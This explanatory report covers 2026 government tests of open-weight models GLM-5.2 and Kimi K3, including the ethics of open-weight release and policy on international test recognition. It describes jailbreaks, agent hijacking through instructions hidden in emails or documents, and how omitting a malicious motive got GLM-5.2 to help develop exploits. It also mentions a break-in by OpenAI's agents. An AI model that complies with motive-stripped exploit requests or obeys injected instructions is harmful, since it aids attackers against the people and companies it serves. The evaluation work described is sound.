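### A government test after release: GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI, an American government body, finished testing the model on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking or for the model's safeguards, so CAISI supplied evidence that the developer had not.

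For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran a compressed version on its own servers, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

CAISI then combined many tests into one measure of ability, using a statistical method designed for school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

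chance that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to about 91%. The method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. The overall scale used results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks.

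By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Individual scores varied much more:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: developing exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
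| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on the public science questions, where every model scored close to the maximum. It fell far behind them on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard benchmarks, but on a coding test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai may have reported its results accurately, but the private test suggests that they made the model look stronger than it was.

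#### Mixed findings on safeguards

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks when CAISI asked it to develop exploits step by step without an openly malicious purpose, so an attacker could get help by leaving out the motive.

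On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct, so the results don't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It resisted custom-made attacks better than other open models, though not as well as the American closed models. Resistance to hijacking protects a company using the model from outsiders, but it doesn't stop users from misusing the model themselves.

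CAISI acknowledges that its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. It switched off the closed models' separate filters for the capability tests, but it left every model's trained refusals in place and tested no modified versions, so the assessment didn't estimate worst-case capability.

Z.ai soon reported that further training had produced a model, GLM-5.3, that more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. An attacker would have needed considerable skill and money to achieve the same gain, but CAISI's score for the released model gave little indication that it was possible.

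#### A joint test before the weights came out

The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot offered the model online on 16 July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

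The institutes had a week to test the model because it was hosted before its weights were released, though the hosting setup limited which tests they could run. Neither institute set a score at which Moonshot should hold back the weights. De Mooy reports that the Trump administration had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, yet these two reports on Chinese models still appeared. If CAISI has otherwise followed that instruction, Americans may learn more from their government about Chinese open models than about American ones.

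Britain has no statutory power to make developers give it access to their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed this among the gaps in British policy, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

### Whether a national rule can reach foreign weights

A person in Berlin can download a model that a company in Beijing has uploaded to an American website. A government that objects can act against the developer, the companies that host or run the model, or the people who use it.

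The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe, including by direct download. Those whose models pose systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the Commission some influence over companies with European customers, but a developer that only gives away weights and has no European business could probably ignore a fine.

Cheung and Wang argue that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang's claim is too broad for closed models, given the export-control order against Anthropic, but it is more persuasive for weights that are already public. Export controls also wouldn't keep foreign weights out of the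 United States.

MacCarthy would act against the intermediaries between developers and users. Most users get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop legitimate American users from using the models while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that governments still ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals obtain them.

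The effect of a ban on hosting would depend on the attacker. It would make a very large model harder to use for a novice who can't afford eight expensive processors, but it would do little against a foreign state or someone running a small model at home. It would also hurt some defenders, such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

A developer's own government is usually best able to control whether a model is released. The Chinese government could stop Z.ai from publishing a model, whereas the US government could only try to limit its spread once people had copies. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to seek cooperation with China and to require safety reviews of both open and closed models as a condition of access to the American market. He argues that exempting open models gives away a bargaining advantage.

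### What mutual recognition of tests would need

Mutual recognition means that one government accepts another's test results without repeating the work. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that close allies can already agree on a method and publish one set of findings. The two institutes, AISI and CAISI, had also separately reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and CAISI found the same on its combined measure of hacking.

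Exact scores are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation, 24% in the joint report and 24.4% according to Z.ai. A rule against releasing models that score above 23% would allow GLM-5.2's release based on CAISI's score but block it based on the other two. Small differences in setup can easily produce such gaps. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Governments would need a common test protocol that specifies such details.

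Tests would also have to use the same file, which a published fingerprint could confirm. A country that requires testing a model after it has been fine-tuned for harm shouldn't accept a test of the released version alone.

Trust is a bigger problem between rival governments. American officials might doubt a laboratory run by a Chinese ministry, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department. Each government could test the model itself, but testing it before release would require the developer to give the weights to a foreign state. The most important tests may also involve classified hacking techniques or dangerous biological knowledge that governments won't share. The governments could start with public tests and ordinary software flaws, where they would have less to hide.

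A government can accept another country's test results and still make its own decision. European and American medicines regulators accept many of each other's factory inspections but decide separately which drugs to approve. Similarly, Britain could accept an American score for Kimi K3 and still set a lower limit because its hospitals patch software more slowly.

Support for common testing is growing. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada, other countries and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Microsoft signed the July letter against premature restrictions on open weights, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for countries to align their tests. For open weights,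 developers would also have to wait for the results before publishing. Moonshot published Kimi K3 four days after the British and American findings, and no rule in either country required it to read them before release.
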